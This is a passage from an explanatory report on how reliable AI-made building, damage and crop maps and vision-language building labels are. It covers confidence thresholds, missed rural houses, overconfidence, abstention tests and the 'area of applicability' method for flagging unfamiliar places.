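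The cells are also very large. At the level Google uses, the grid divides the Earth's surface into 1,536 cells averaging about 330,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Vietnam. A capital city, farmland and desert can all fall in one cell and get the same threshold. If most of the footprints in a cell belong to metal-roofed buildings in the city, the threshold will suit the city, and precision in the thatched villages may be much lower than the stated 90%.

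### Buildings without a score

The extra images can provide the table's "kept" and "right" columns but not the recall, because every image was centred on something that a detector or a person had already picked out. The sample therefore contains no buildings that everyone had missed. Sirko and colleagues acknowledge that filtering by these thresholds has an "unknown effect on recall". They measured recall on the fully labelled test images, and Google Research publishes newer curves for settlements of different densities, but neither gives the recall for a particular cell.

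At the threshold of 0.80, the map of the dry district is missing 730 of the 1,000 buildings. The model had drawn correct footprints for 180 of these, but the threshold removed them. This is excess deferral, and a user could undo it by lowering the threshold, though that would also let in more false footprints. The other 550 buildings are not in the file at any score. Better calibration or error ranking would not recover them, because both act only on existing footprints.

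Selective prediction is meant to pass withheld cases to someone else, but a map filtered by confidence score just omits them. Once the threshold removes a footprint, the place looks the same as ground the model classified with high confidence as empty. An area can also be blank because clouds hid the ground or because the newest image was several years old. Google also leaves out conflict zones and other sensitive areas to protect the people there. A user who sees only the footprints can't tell which of these reasons applies.

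Comparing two maps can reveal some of the missing buildings, much as disagreement between models can signal an unfamiliar input. *Uncovering large inconsistencies between machine learning derived gridded settlement datasets* compares maps by Google, Meta and Microsoft across 44 African countries and finds that they often conflict. When Chamberlain and colleagues (2024) compared four sets of African building footprints in pairs, agreement was mostly between 0.40 and 0.60, where 1 means identical maps. But disagreement alone doesn't show which map is wrong, and comparing maps can't reveal a house that is missing from all of them.

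### Which buildings the maps get wrong

*A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets* (Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the World Bank, tested seven datasets against reference building footprints in 135 cities, towns and communities, many in poorer countries. The footprints came from humanitarian mapping campaigns, World Bank projects, a satellite-imagery competition and a survey of informal settlements in Cape Town.

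Three of the products show individual buildings. Overture Maps combines volunteers' mapping with AI detections, while the Global Building Atlas and 3D-GloBFP rely mainly on satellite data and existing footprints. The table gives the median result across the study areas. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect.

| Product | Precision | Recall | F1 | False share of footprints of 20–40 m² |
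|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overture Maps | 72% | 93% | 0.79 | 71% |
| Global Building Atlas | 53% | 72% | 0.56 | 81% |
| 3D-GloBFP | 46% | 45% | 0.46 | 78% |

Between 71% and 81% of the smallest footprints matched no reference building. Some of these may still be real buildings, because the reference data could be incomplete or older than the map, and a footprint also counted as unmatched if it overlapped a real building too little or covered only a fragment of one. Even so, a small footprint is weaker evidence of a house than a large one. Small buildings were also harder to find. The buildings missing from the Global Building Atlas had a median area of 63 square metres, compared with 98 for those it matched. 3D-GloBFP showed a similar pattern, but Overture did not.

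The comparison left out every building under 20 square metres, to avoid counting drawing errors. A round house five metres across covers 19.6 square metres, so the results don't cover houses of that size or smaller.

The other four products are grids that record whether each square of ground is built up, or how much of it is. Their accuracy rose strongly with building density, with a rank correlation between 0.58 and 0.75, where 1 would mean that a denser square kilometre always scored higher. F1 was generally lowest where there were fewer than 20 buildings per square kilometre and highest where there were more than 300.

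Scores are lower in sparse areas partly because the same number of false detections makes up a larger share of the buildings mapped. If a map finds all 10 houses in a square kilometre and mistakes five rocks for houses, its precision is 67%. If it finds all 300 houses in a denser square kilometre and makes the same five mistakes, its precision is 98%. A low F1 score in a sparse area therefore doesn't prove that the model is worse at recognising each house, though the map is still less reliable there.

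The Google grid in the study was Open Buildings 2.5D Temporal, a newer product that uses coarser images than the footprints do and covered only 70 of the 135 areas. The study doesn't evaluate the confidence scores of the original footprints. Overture's lead also calls for some caution because, as Balogun and colleagues point out, Overture shares source data with some of the reference footprints. In *Global Building Area Estimation Products*, Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues (2026) tested four products' estimates of building area against a separate set of hand-drawn footprints. The Global Building Atlas or Microsoft's TEMPO grid, not Overture, generally came first, depending on the measure.

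*Auditing geospatial datasets for biases* (Gevaert, Buunk and van den Homberg, 2024) examined whose buildings are missing from four datasets in Tanzania and the Philippines, which neither ranking shows. It used a fairness test called equality of opportunity, which compares the chances that real buildings in different groups appear on the map. The chances were most unequal between urban and rural areas. In Tanzania, a building's chance of appearing in OpenStreetMap or Overture also depended heavily on how wealthy and how densely populated the area was. Since the grid products did worst in sparse settlements, rural households are more likely to be missing than urban ones.

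All four datasets were less accurate than the researchers had expected. OpenStreetMap and Open Buildings had the best balance between missed and false buildings, with Open Buildings using a single confidence threshold of 0.7 for both countries. AI isn't the only cause of omissions, because OpenStreetMap also has gaps and volunteers drew much of it by hand. The kind of bias differed between the datasets and between the two countries, so a good result in one country is weak evidence about another.

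### Damage maps after earthquakes and floods

After a disaster, a model may have to find buildings it has never seen and also judge whether they are damaged. Gençoğlu and Ekenel (2026), in *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains*, trained a leading model on xBD, the standard collection of before-and-after images from 19 disasters. They then tested it on other disasters, with these F1 scores in percent:

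| Test images | Finding buildings | Grading damage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| xBD | 85 | 75 | 78 |
| Hurricane Ida, United States, 2021 | 89 | 20 | 41 |
| Floods, Pakistan, 2022 | 60 | 16 | 30 |
| Earthquake, Türkiye, 2023 | 84 | 0 | 25 |

In Louisiana and Türkiye, the model found the buildings about as well as it had on xBD but graded the damage badly. In Pakistan it also had trouble finding the buildings, while a version trained on Pakistani images scored 88 at finding them. The zero for Türkiye makes the model look worse than it was, because the damage score is a harmonic mean over four levels of damage, and complete failure on one level, here minor damage, brings it close to zero. For destroyed buildings alone, the score was 18. Gençoğlu and Ekenel modified the model and raised the overall score to 57 in Pakistan, but to only 27 in Türkiye.

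*BRIGHT* (2025), a dataset of 14 disasters, allows a similar test with radar images, which can be taken through cloud. Seven models trained on part of every disaster averaged 48% to 52% on a measure of overlap between the predicted and true damage maps. All seven averaged below 40% when tested on disasters left out of their training. Adding one labelled image pair from the new disaster for training, and another for checking the model, raised the best model's average from 39% to 43%.

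It is still unclear how well such models handle mud-brick houses. The nearest test in *BRIGHT* is the 2023 earthquake in Morocco, which struck mountain villages where many houses have earth or stone walls. The models scored only 42% to 44% there, even after training on images from the same earthquake. But they did no better on average for the 2024 earthquake on Japan's Noto peninsula, where houses are mostly wooden. *BRIGHT* reports results by disaster, not by wall material, and earthquake damage is hard to see from above, so the low Moroccan score can't be attributed to the walls.

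Teams use these models in such places anyway. After an earthquake in eastern Afghanistan in August 2025, UN-SPIDER, the United Nations programme for satellite data in disasters, published a damage map made with a model from Wuhan University. The map showed 1,280 damaged buildings in Kuz Kunar, the district at the epicentre, and 8,718 in the whole area. The training images were twice as sharp as the Afghan ones, and UN-SPIDER describes the model as suited to "complex urban environments", but the earthquake destroyed many villages. UN-SPIDER published the counts without an error rate or range.

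A misleading cue of the kind that Jones and colleagues studied also affects damage maps. Damaged buildings usually stand close together, so a model can do well by judging the surroundings instead of the building itself. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), also from Wuhan University, tested nine models for this in *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*. All nine missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among intact ones. When the researchers pasted intact buildings, with their pixels unchanged, into damaged neighbourhoods outside flood zones, the models labelled 73% to 87% of them damaged.

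Isolated damage is rare in xBD but can be common elsewhere. In xBD's disasters other than floods, 10% of damaged buildings had mostly intact surroundings, compared with 43% in the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes. A model that relies on a building's surroundings would probably miss an earth house that collapsed between intact concrete ones. Guo and colleagues added two small models that weigh the evidence from the building itself, which reduced errors by 8% to 18% on buildings that differed from their neighbours.

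None of these tests checked whether confidence fell along with accuracy. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes the Microsoft platform of the same name, which gives the clearest warnings. Analysts label some buildings in the new images and train a new model on them, which avoids part of the problem because the examples can include local houses. The platform marks buildings under cloud as "unknown", which covered 65,000 of the 110,000 footprints around Black River in Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa in 2025. When images of Venezuela's coast gave different results for the same building in 2026, the team recorded the disagreement for later review.

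HASTE also gives a range for its totals, such as its estimate of 31,000 damaged buildings around Black River, which has a 95% confidence interval of 26,000 to 37,000. The interval is based on a sample of buildings that people checked on the images, so it doesn't account for damage that is invisible from above. The total also covers only buildings larger than 50 square metres, which excludes round houses less than about eight metres across.

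These warnings concern clouds, conflicting images and sampling error, so they would not identify a type of house that the model judges badly in a clear image. An outside test of a map of the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, which the team made before HASTE, found that it correctly identified 94% of undamaged health facilities but only 43% of damaged ones. One reason for the missed damage was that the map did not count rubble outside a building's footprint. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human experts still make most operational damage maps, though they are slow when several disasters strike at once.

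Omissions also carry over from one map to the next. HASTE assigns damage to building footprints from existing datasets, including Overture's, so a house missing from those footprints before the earthquake can't be counted as damaged afterwards.

### Population counts and aid

WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, uses Open Buildings in its population estimates. TechTrendsKE's *Google's Open Buildings 2.5D Temporal Dataset Supports Urbanization* reports that United Nations agencies and governments use these estimates, and that in Nigeria the data helped to identify areas where children had missed routine vaccinations. *New Data Release* (2026), from Columbia University's research centre CIESIN, announces a new map of Nigerian settlements that combines building footprints with roads, railways and other satellite data. These additional sources may reveal some settlements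 missing from the footprints.

If an agency in the hypothetical example uses the local thresholds for 90% precision and assumes five people per footprint, it will estimate 4,500 people in the town and 1,500 in the dry district, although each has 5,000. If it then distributes 10,000 mosquito nets in proportion to these estimates, the town will get 7,500 and the dry district 2,500.

With a threshold of 0.65 in both places, the estimates are 4,500 and 3,750, and the dry district gets about 4,550 nets. The less precise map gives the fairer result because false footprints offset some of the missing houses. Balogun and colleagues found errors cancelling out in real data. Of the three footprint products they compared, 3D-GloBFP was the worst at locating individual buildings but came closest to the correct total area.

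Errors that cancel out in a building count still matter to a vaccination team going from house to house. In the dry district, a team using the map with the lower threshold would go to 300 places with no matching house and miss 550 real ones. It would discover the false locations on arrival, after wasted trips, but it might never learn about the missed houses, and the families in them would go unvaccinated.

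To measure how many buildings a map misses, surveyors would have to check randomly chosen pieces of ground, including those that look empty on the map. This is expensive where settlement is sparse. More than 90% of the images that Sirko and colleagues sampled across Africa contained no buildings. At that rate, a surveyor would have to examine over 1,000 random images to find 100 with buildings.

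## Naming a building's type, age or identity from a photograph

A footprint shows a building's location, but planners preparing for floods or earthquakes also need to know its materials, height and use. Street photographs show some of this. Vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and reply in text, can answer such questions without special training. Three studies have tested these models, one each on houses in Jakarta, buildings with Wikipedia pages and heritage sites in the Philippines. None reports how confident the models were, so the evidence on confidence comes from other kinds of pictures.

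### Houses in North Jakarta

*AI vs Human Expert Reasoning* compares three models with human experts on Google Street View images of Penjaringan, a poor district on Jakarta's northern coast. Tidal floods are frequent there, and many residents built their own houses and extended them gradually. Civil engineers and architects who knew Indonesian buildings labelled the images. On 6,000 images, each model agreed with the experts about 70% of the time. The study appeared in July 2026, but its models all date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

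| Question | Options | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of storeys | 6 | 81% | 77% | 80% |
| Construction material | 8 | 68% | 72% | 71% |
| Current use | 12 | 61% | 65% | 62% |

The number of storeys is usually visible from the street, but a building's use often isn't. A house with a shop in the front room can look like any other house, and the models often confused mixed-use buildings with purely residential ones. Experts also find it hard to tell them apart without visiting, so some of the disagreements may not be the models' mistakes.

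These averages can hide failures on rare buildings, as in the hypothetical survey. Most of the district's buildings are reinforced concrete and brick, but some wooden stilt houses remain in coastal settlements such as Kamal Muara and Muara Angke.

The models also had no way to express doubt. The list of materials includes "Other Natural Material", which could cover an unusual wall, but it has no option for uncertainty. If a model could not identify the material of the main building, the prompt instructed it to infer the answer from similar buildings nearby. A model could therefore label a half-hidden wooden house as brick because the rest of the row is brick, when it would be more useful to admit doubt. Damage-mapping models learned a similar shortcut from their training data, whereas these models were instructed to use it.

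In an earlier round with 2,000 images, Gemini sometimes gave answers that were not on the list, in up to 1.5% of cases for construction. The researchers treated these as hallucinations. Some may have been, but an answer outside the list can also mean that the list does not fit the building.

The researchers then mapped labels for about 30,000 buildings. If the agreement rates hold across the map, experts would dispute the construction material of 8,000 to 10,000 buildings and the use of 10,000 to 12,000. The researchers say that the labels need further checks, but the map doesn't show how uncertain each label is, so a surveyor can't tell which buildings to check first. If a wooden stilt house is labelled as brick, officials may misjudge the flood risk to its residents.

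Many other buildings were left off the map because the researchers discarded 53% of the 63,729 images they collected. They removed faulty images and buildings more than about 10 metres from a mapped road, and used another vision-language model to remove views blocked by trees or vehicles. These filters detect poor views but don't identify unfamiliar buildings. They probably excluded many houses in narrow alleys, which Street View cars have trouble reaching, so people in the densest informal settlements may be the least likely to appear in the data.

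### Dating famous and little-known buildings

*Beyond Memorization* (Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a building's fame helps AI models date it from a photograph. The researchers collected photographs of 55,546 buildings from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikimedia Commons, covering 157 countries and construction dates from 1001 to 2024. They asked more than 30 models for each building's year of construction and measured its fame by a year's worth of Wikipedia page views. The table shows how often three of the models came within five years of the correct date.

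| Page views | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | YearCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 24% | 19% | 20% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 27% | 21% | 20% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 32% | 24% | 17% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 40% | 28% | 16% |
| Over 100,000 | 58% | 49% | 10% |

Gemini was more than twice as accurate on the most famous buildings as on the least famous. The percentages imply that the top group contained only 113 buildings, which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The gap is far larger.

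Szu-Tu and colleagues conclude that the commercial models were partly recalling dates from their training data. The researchers' own model, YearCLIP, which they trained on other photographs in the collection, did worse on famous buildings than on obscure ones. This is evidence that famous buildings are not simply easier to date. The researchers suggest that landmarks are harder to date from their appearance because many combine several styles or have been renovated.

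A model might reasonably be much more confident in a date it has read many times than in one it estimates from the shape of the windows. But it gives both as a single year, so a user can't tell whether the date was recalled or estimated. The test also understates the problem for ordinary houses, because even the most obscure buildings in it have a Wikipedia page.

### Why the African error is hard to interpret

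The results by continent seem to offer a direct measure of what scarce data does. These are the figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Continent | Average error | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 63 years | 25% |
| Europe | 58 years | 26% |
| Asia | 39 years | 38% |
| Americas | 24 years | 31% |
| Australia | 21 years | 33% |

A lack of data does not seem to explain the differences in error between continents. Africa supplied only a small fraction of the photographs and had the largest average error, but the error was nearly as large in Europe, which supplied 22.5% of the photographs and whose buildings are among the best documented in the world. Asia supplied only 6.3%, yet Gemini dated more of its buildings to within five years than those of any other continent.

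Europe's buildings are older, which probably explains its result. Gemini's average error was 18 years for buildings from 1900 to 1950 but 175 years for those from 1150 to 1400. Suppose all the buildings on one continent date from the later period, while on another 90% do and 10% date from the earlier one. Even if the model dated buildings of the same age equally well on both continents, its average error would be 18 years on the first and 34 on the second.

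This is an inference, because Szu-Tu and colleagues report errors by continent and by period but not by both together. That gap matters even more for Africa. If the African photographs show mostly modern buildings, an average error of 63 years is very poor, and scarce data may well be the cause. But if they include many medieval mosques and churches, the model may be no worse there than in Europe. Age and scarcity also overlap, because few very old buildings survive for a model to learn from. A fair comparison would match African and European buildings by century and page views. Judging by the percentages, though, the test set included only 122 African buildings, so each group would be very small.

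Renovation also makes buildings harder to date. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error was 21 years for unrenovated buildings and 35 years for renovated ones. The correct answer is the original construction year, but the photograph may show a much newer front. A photograph can therefore lack the necessary information even when the building looks familiar, as with the inhabited hall that looks like a warehouse.

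### Recognising heritage sites in the Philippines

Recognising a particular building is harder than recognising its type, and De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti (2026) measured the difference in *Tanawpamana*. They tested seven models on one photograph of each of 499 sites in the Philippine heritage registry, including churches, bridges, forts and old houses. The models had to match a photograph to one of four names, or a name to one of four photographs. In the easy version, the wrong options came from other categories, so a church might appear with a bridge, a fort and a monument. In the hard version, all four options belonged to the same category.

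Accuracy was between 90% and 99% on the easy questions and between 59% and 93% on the hard ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest on both, dropping 6 percentage points on the hard questions. The other six models dropped 26 to 32 points, and none scored above 70% on the hard questions. The easy questions therefore mostly test whether a model can tell a church from a bridge. A visitor who wants to know which church they are looking at needs a model that can answer the hard questions, usually without a list of four names to choose from.

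A four-option question also gives a model no way to decline, and it gives credit for lucky guesses. A model that recognised 45% of the sites and guessed the rest at random would score about 59%, the same as the weakest model on the hard questions. De Leon and colleagues marked replies without a valid choice as wrong, the same as a confident wrong name. They found that most of these replies either were too long or said that the right answer was not among the options. That claim was always false, but a user could at least have told from it that the model had not recognised the site.

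*ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, 2026) tested whether 25 models could match different images of the same building, such as photographs and floor plans. Scores ranged from 10% to 84%, while random guessing would give 25%. The lowest scores probably fell below chance because the researchers chose wrong options that looked like the right one. A model that scores 10% would be more useful if it could decline to answer, but the test doesn't allow this.

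Photographs also made it harder for models to use what they had learned from text. De Leon and colleagues asked models which of four areas of the country a site was in. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 91% of the time when given the site's name and 84% when given only the photograph. Accuracy fell by 24 percentage points for both GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A chatbot that answers well about a named church may do much worse with a picture of the same church.

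#### Mindanao and the missing photographs

Mindanao, in the southern Philippines, has few well-documented sites, but the models averaged 69.1% on its hard questions, the same as in the rest of the country. This is weak evidence of equal performance, because only 52 of the 481 sites in the hard questions were in Mindanao and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7.7 points worse to 7.5 points better for Mindanao. A large disadvantage is unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a five-point one.

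A bigger problem is that the test can only include sites with public photographs. De Leon and colleagues wanted 15 sites per category from each area, but in Mindanao they could not find enough photographs to reach this target in any category. The sites they did find may be better known online than most, and models may have seen them in training.

Models were less accurate on the hard questions about sites with the highest official status (62%) than about other sites (74%). About half of the gap arose because the first group contains many churches, which the models often mixed up. The rest is unexplained, but it suggests that official status is a poor guide to how familiar a building is to a model.

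### Confidence in answers about ordinary pictures

Confidence scores could have made these systems safer if they had been lower for wrong answers. The available tests of these scores use everyday photographs, diagrams and general knowledge questions, so they show only whether the scores work on easier tasks.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) reports the most extreme result. Erol tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model small enough for a single consumer graphics card, on 2,000 questions about ordinary photographs. The model's mean confidence, measured as the average probability of the tokens in each answer, was 0.999, but only 55.6% of its answers were right. Every answer would have passed a confidence threshold of 0.9, including the roughly 44% that were wrong.

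Erol warns that this may partly be an artefact of short answers, because a model can put nearly all its probability on a single word, right or wrong. He concludes that the score is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. This may be slightly too strong, since differences as small as that between 0.998 and 0.9999 could still rank some right answers above wrong ones. To choose a sensible threshold, though, users would need labelled examples from the place where they intend to use the model.

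Some models do much better when they state their confidence in words. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, used a measure called expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps according to the number of answers in each. Zero is perfect. These are the results on factual questions about pictures, probably the closest of their tests to naming a building:

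| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 50% | 0.37 |
| InternVL3 78B | 44% | 0.40 |

Most models were overconfident, but OpenAI's o3, which can work with an image as part of its reasoning, was much better calibrated. More recent models may have improved further, so the failures of older and smaller models do not establish a limit on the technology.

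Presenting a problem as an image rather than text seems to make most models' calibration worse. Xuan and colleagues tested the same problems in both forms. GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.22 with images and 0.13 with text, and the open models showed the same pattern. For o3, the error was small in both cases and slightly lower with images.

A model can be confidently wrong because it misreads the picture and then reasons correctly from the mistake. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reviewed wrong answers given with relatively high confidence and found that the most common cause was a visual detail the model had misperceived or invented. In a building survey, a model might mistake painted timber for plaster. Everything it then writes about plaster walls may be accurate, so its explanation would give a reader no reason to doubt the label.

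Their method trains a model to state separate confidence scores for what it sees and how it reasons, and it improves calibration considerably. However, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found that the resulting scores still depend little on the model's description of the image. When they replaced that description with a different one, the original model's confidence barely changed in about 40% of comparisons. After the calibration training, it barely changed in 82% to 90%.

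Yang and colleagues also compared the model's confidence just before and just after it wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". Confidence didn't consistently fall in either version. A Jakarta planner therefore couldn't assume that a model's confidence score would fall when it wrote such phrases about a wall.

These were small models working on mathematical problems, but the results suggest a risk for unfamiliar buildings. A model can become well calibrated by learning how often it is right on a type of question, without checking whether it has read a particular picture correctly. Its confidence scores could then be accurate on average but too high for stilt houses, as they were for the rare buildings in the hypothetical survey. Models are similarly overconfident on questions about unfamiliar cultures that don't involve pictures. In *MSQA* (2026), most models were right only 20%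 to 50% of the time when they reported confidence above 90%.

### Tests that allow "I don't know"

A limited search found no test that gives credit for "I don't know" on photographs of local buildings, though one may exist. De Leon and colleagues' questions could be turned into such a test with small changes. A tester could add "I don't know" to the answer options, remove the correct name from the options in some questions, and record the model's confidence in each answer. The results would show whether models decline more often on sites they would otherwise get wrong, and whether they do so as reliably for sites in Mindanao as for sites in Manila.

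Existing tests that let a vision-language model decline mostly use questions that nobody could answer from the picture. *Dr. No* (2026) describes two of them, UNK-VQA and MM-UPD. According to *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026), UNK-VQA alters everyday photographs and questions, for example by hiding an object or leaving out a necessary detail. One part of MM-UPD removes the right answer from the list, which resembles the problem of an unknown class. But recognising that a question has no answer is different from recognising that someone else could answer it. For example, an architect from Jakarta could identify the stilt house, so the model needs to signal that the building is identifiable but that it can't identify it.

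Models struggle even with the simpler task of recognising when a question can't be answered from what they are shown. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested whether models declined spatial questions that an obstruction made unanswerable. No model both declined more than 55% of these questions and was correct in more than 55% of its refusals. *KilometerVision* (2026) comes closer to testing local buildings, with landmarks from cities such as Amsterdam and Venice. It shows a model a video of a route and asks how far away a landmark was, with "not seen" as an extra option. However, a model can correctly choose "not seen" without recognising the building, because the option is only about whether the landmark appeared in the video.

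The closest test of attribution uses museum objects. In *Pothen*, Jiang, Kabir and colleagues (2026) showed nine models photographs of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty and asked for each object's title, culture, period, place of origin and maker. Where the museum had left a field empty, models earned credit for saying the answer was unknown or uncertain, which they did 65% of the time. Where the museum had recorded an answer, they matched it 42% of the time.

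The 65% is encouraging, but it measures whether models are cautious where curators are. If a curator knew the maker and the model did not, "unknown" scored no better than a wrong name, so guessing could not lower the model's score. The test therefore doesn't show how often models recognise the limits of their own knowledge.

Many of the wrong attributions followed an object's style. One model attributed an American butter dish from 1885 to Europe, another to Japan and a third to China. A model could make the same mistake with a colonial church in the Philippines that resembles churches in Spain or Mexico, because the style would be familiar even though the building was not. Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that a confidence threshold works worst when a familiar feature points to the wrong answer.

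Jiang and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 mini to identify the specific object in each photograph. It gave an identification for only 16 of the 750 (about 2%), and the researchers could verify 3 of those.

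## Crop maps: marking where the training data do not apply

The North Jakarta map labels every building but doesn't show which labels are uncertain. Researchers who make environmental maps have developed a way to flag unreliable areas. They compare the measurements at each place with those in the training data and mark the places where the two differ too much. Crop maps need this kind of warning because labelled fields are plentiful in the European Union and the United States but scarce in much of the world. However, the method can miss an unfamiliar crop if its measurements resemble those in the training data.

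### From satellite images to crop labels

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same ground about every five days, in pixels as small as 10 by 10 metres. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so mapmakers calculate greenness as (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red). Over a season, each pixel's greenness follows a curve that rises as the crop grows and falls as it ripens. Surveyors record what grows in a sample of fields. Mapmakers use those records to train a model to identify crops from their curves, then use the model to label every other pixel in the region.

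Small fields make this harder. In *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal*, Lisaius, Keshav and colleagues (2026) studied an area where cowpea fields averaged 0.24 hectares in 2021. A square field of that size is 49 metres across and covers about 24 pixels. Most of these lie along the field's edge, where the signal may include a neighbour's crop. Many farmers also grow two crops in one field. The surveyors recorded both, but the models were trained only on the main one. A field of millet with cowpea between the rows therefore counts as millet, and the cowpea is missing from the map even when the model classifies the field correctly.

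Minor crops have few labels partly because they are grown in fewer fields. The 551 crop fields in the Senegalese data for 2018 include 225 of millet and 24 of cowpea. Labels are also expensive to collect in most poorer countries, where someone has to visit the fields. In France, farmers who claim European subsidies declare their crops, with penalties for false reports, which produces a huge supply of labels. In *Combining Deep Learning and Street View Imagery to Map Smallholder Crop Types*, Laguarta Soler, Friedel and Wang (2023) avoided a field survey in Thailand by identifying crops in roadside photographs. They used separate classes for rice, cassava, maize and sugarcane and put everything else under "other". The models they trained on web images had F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.91 for rice but only 0.49 to 0.62 for "other", the lowest of the five classes each time.

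### The area of applicability

*Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) defines a map's "area of applicability" as the area where the training data allowed the model to learn the relevant relationships, and where the model's measured error should therefore hold. The method is a form of selective prediction that applies a threshold to distance from the training data instead of to the model's confidence.

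The calculation starts with the predictors, the measurements that the model uses, such as rainfall or greenness in August. For each one, the mapmaker subtracts the training average and divides by the standard deviation, so that millimetres of rain and units of greenness become comparable. The mapmaker then multiplies each predictor by its importance, which is how much the model's error grows when someone shuffles that predictor's values. If x is a scaled value and w a weight, the distance from a new pixel k to its nearest training point is

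d(k) = minimum over training points i of √( Σⱼ [wⱼ(xₖⱼ − xᵢⱼ)]² ).

The dissimilarity index is the distance from a pixel to its nearest training point, divided by the average distance between all pairs of training points. A value of 0 means the pixel has the same measurements as a training point. A value above 1 means the pixel is further from its nearest training point than training points are from each other on average.

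In a made-up example, the average distance is 2.0, peak greenness has a weight of 2, and rainfall has a weight of 1. The table compares two new fields with their nearest training fields.

| | Greenness difference × 2 | Rainfall difference × 1 | Distance | Index | With a threshold of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Inside |
| Field B | 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 | 4.0 × 1 = 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | Outside |

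The threshold comes from cross-validation, a standard way to estimate a model's error. The mapmaker divides the training points into groups called folds, trains the model on all but one fold, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this for each fold. Meyer and Pebesma also calculate the index for each training point, using the nearest point in a different fold, because that was the most similar example in the data used to train the model for that test. The threshold is the largest of these values after removing outliers, which are values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. If the lower and upper quartiles are 0.20 and 0.56, the outliers are values above 0.56 + 1.5 × 0.36 = 1.10.

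If a crop map was right 57% of the time in cross-validation, its area of applicability is the area where it should be right about 57% of the time. A prediction inside that area therefore isn't necessarily accurate.

The area also depends on how the mapmaker chose the folds. Meyer and Pebesma simulated 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. With random folds, most points had a near neighbour from their own cluster in another fold, so both the threshold and the estimated error were low. The estimated error was 0.019 and the true error inside the area was 0.022, but the area covered only a small part of the map. When they kept each cluster in one fold, the area became much larger, with an estimated error of 0.036 and a true error of 0.046. Each estimate was therefore roughly right for its own area. A crop mapper who puts pixels from one field into different folds would get a small area, because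 nearly every pixel would have a close match from the same field in another fold.

### Familiar measurements from an unfamiliar crop

To test the method, Meyer and Pebesma created 972 artificial mapping tasks in Europe for which they knew the right answer everywhere. They trained random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees, on 25 to 100 points. Inside the area of applicability, the true error matched the cross-validation error on average, and outside it was much larger. In the example they describe in detail, cross-validation gave a typical error of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside it.

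Disagreement among the trees would not have given the same warning, because its pattern on the map did not match the pattern of errors. Beyond the range of the training data, the spread of a random forest's predictions can stay constant while the error grows, so distance from the training data can be a better signal than disagreement for unfamiliar measurements.

These tests favoured the method, as Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge, because the predictors almost completely determined the right answer. The predictors used for crop maps don't determine what a farmer has planted. Suppose field A contains fonio, a small-grained West African cereal that is missing from the model's list of crops, and that it turns green and ripens much as millet does. The index is still 0.5, so the field is inside the area, and the map shows millet. The index compares only measurements, so it can't reveal that fonio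 is an unknown class.

Even well-documented crops can look too similar from space to separate reliably. *WorldCereal* (Van Tricht, Degerickx and colleagues, 2023) therefore combined wheat, barley and rye into one class in its global maps.

The weights can make the problem worse. A radar measurement might distinguish fonio from millet, with field A differing from the nearest millet field by five standard deviations. If the model could separate the listed crops without that measurement, its weight might be only 0.1. The distance would then grow from 1.0 to √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12, and the index from 0.5 to 0.56. With a weight of 1 and the same average distance, the index would be about 2.5 and the field would be outside. In the simulated example, weighting raised the index's correlation with error from 0.62 to 0.71. But it also hides differences that the model did not have to learn in training,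 much as Li and colleagues' network had no features for telling dogs from cats.

Field B could instead be ordinary millet in an unusually wet valley, which the model would have labelled correctly. Marking it as outside would then be excess deferral. Meyer and Pebesma accept this because they take a high index to mean that the error is unknown, not that it is large. They call the area a "precondition" for reliable predictions, not a guarantee.

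### Evaluations and criticisms

A single training point can bring a whole environment inside the area. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, object that the index treats one isolated example like a dense group of them. They propose also counting how many training points lie within the threshold distance. In two simulations with 100 training points each, they used the index and the count separately to estimate the error across the map:

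| Training points | Variation in error explained by the index | By the count |
|---|---|---|
| Spread at random | 57% | 74% |
| In clusters | 40% | 71% |

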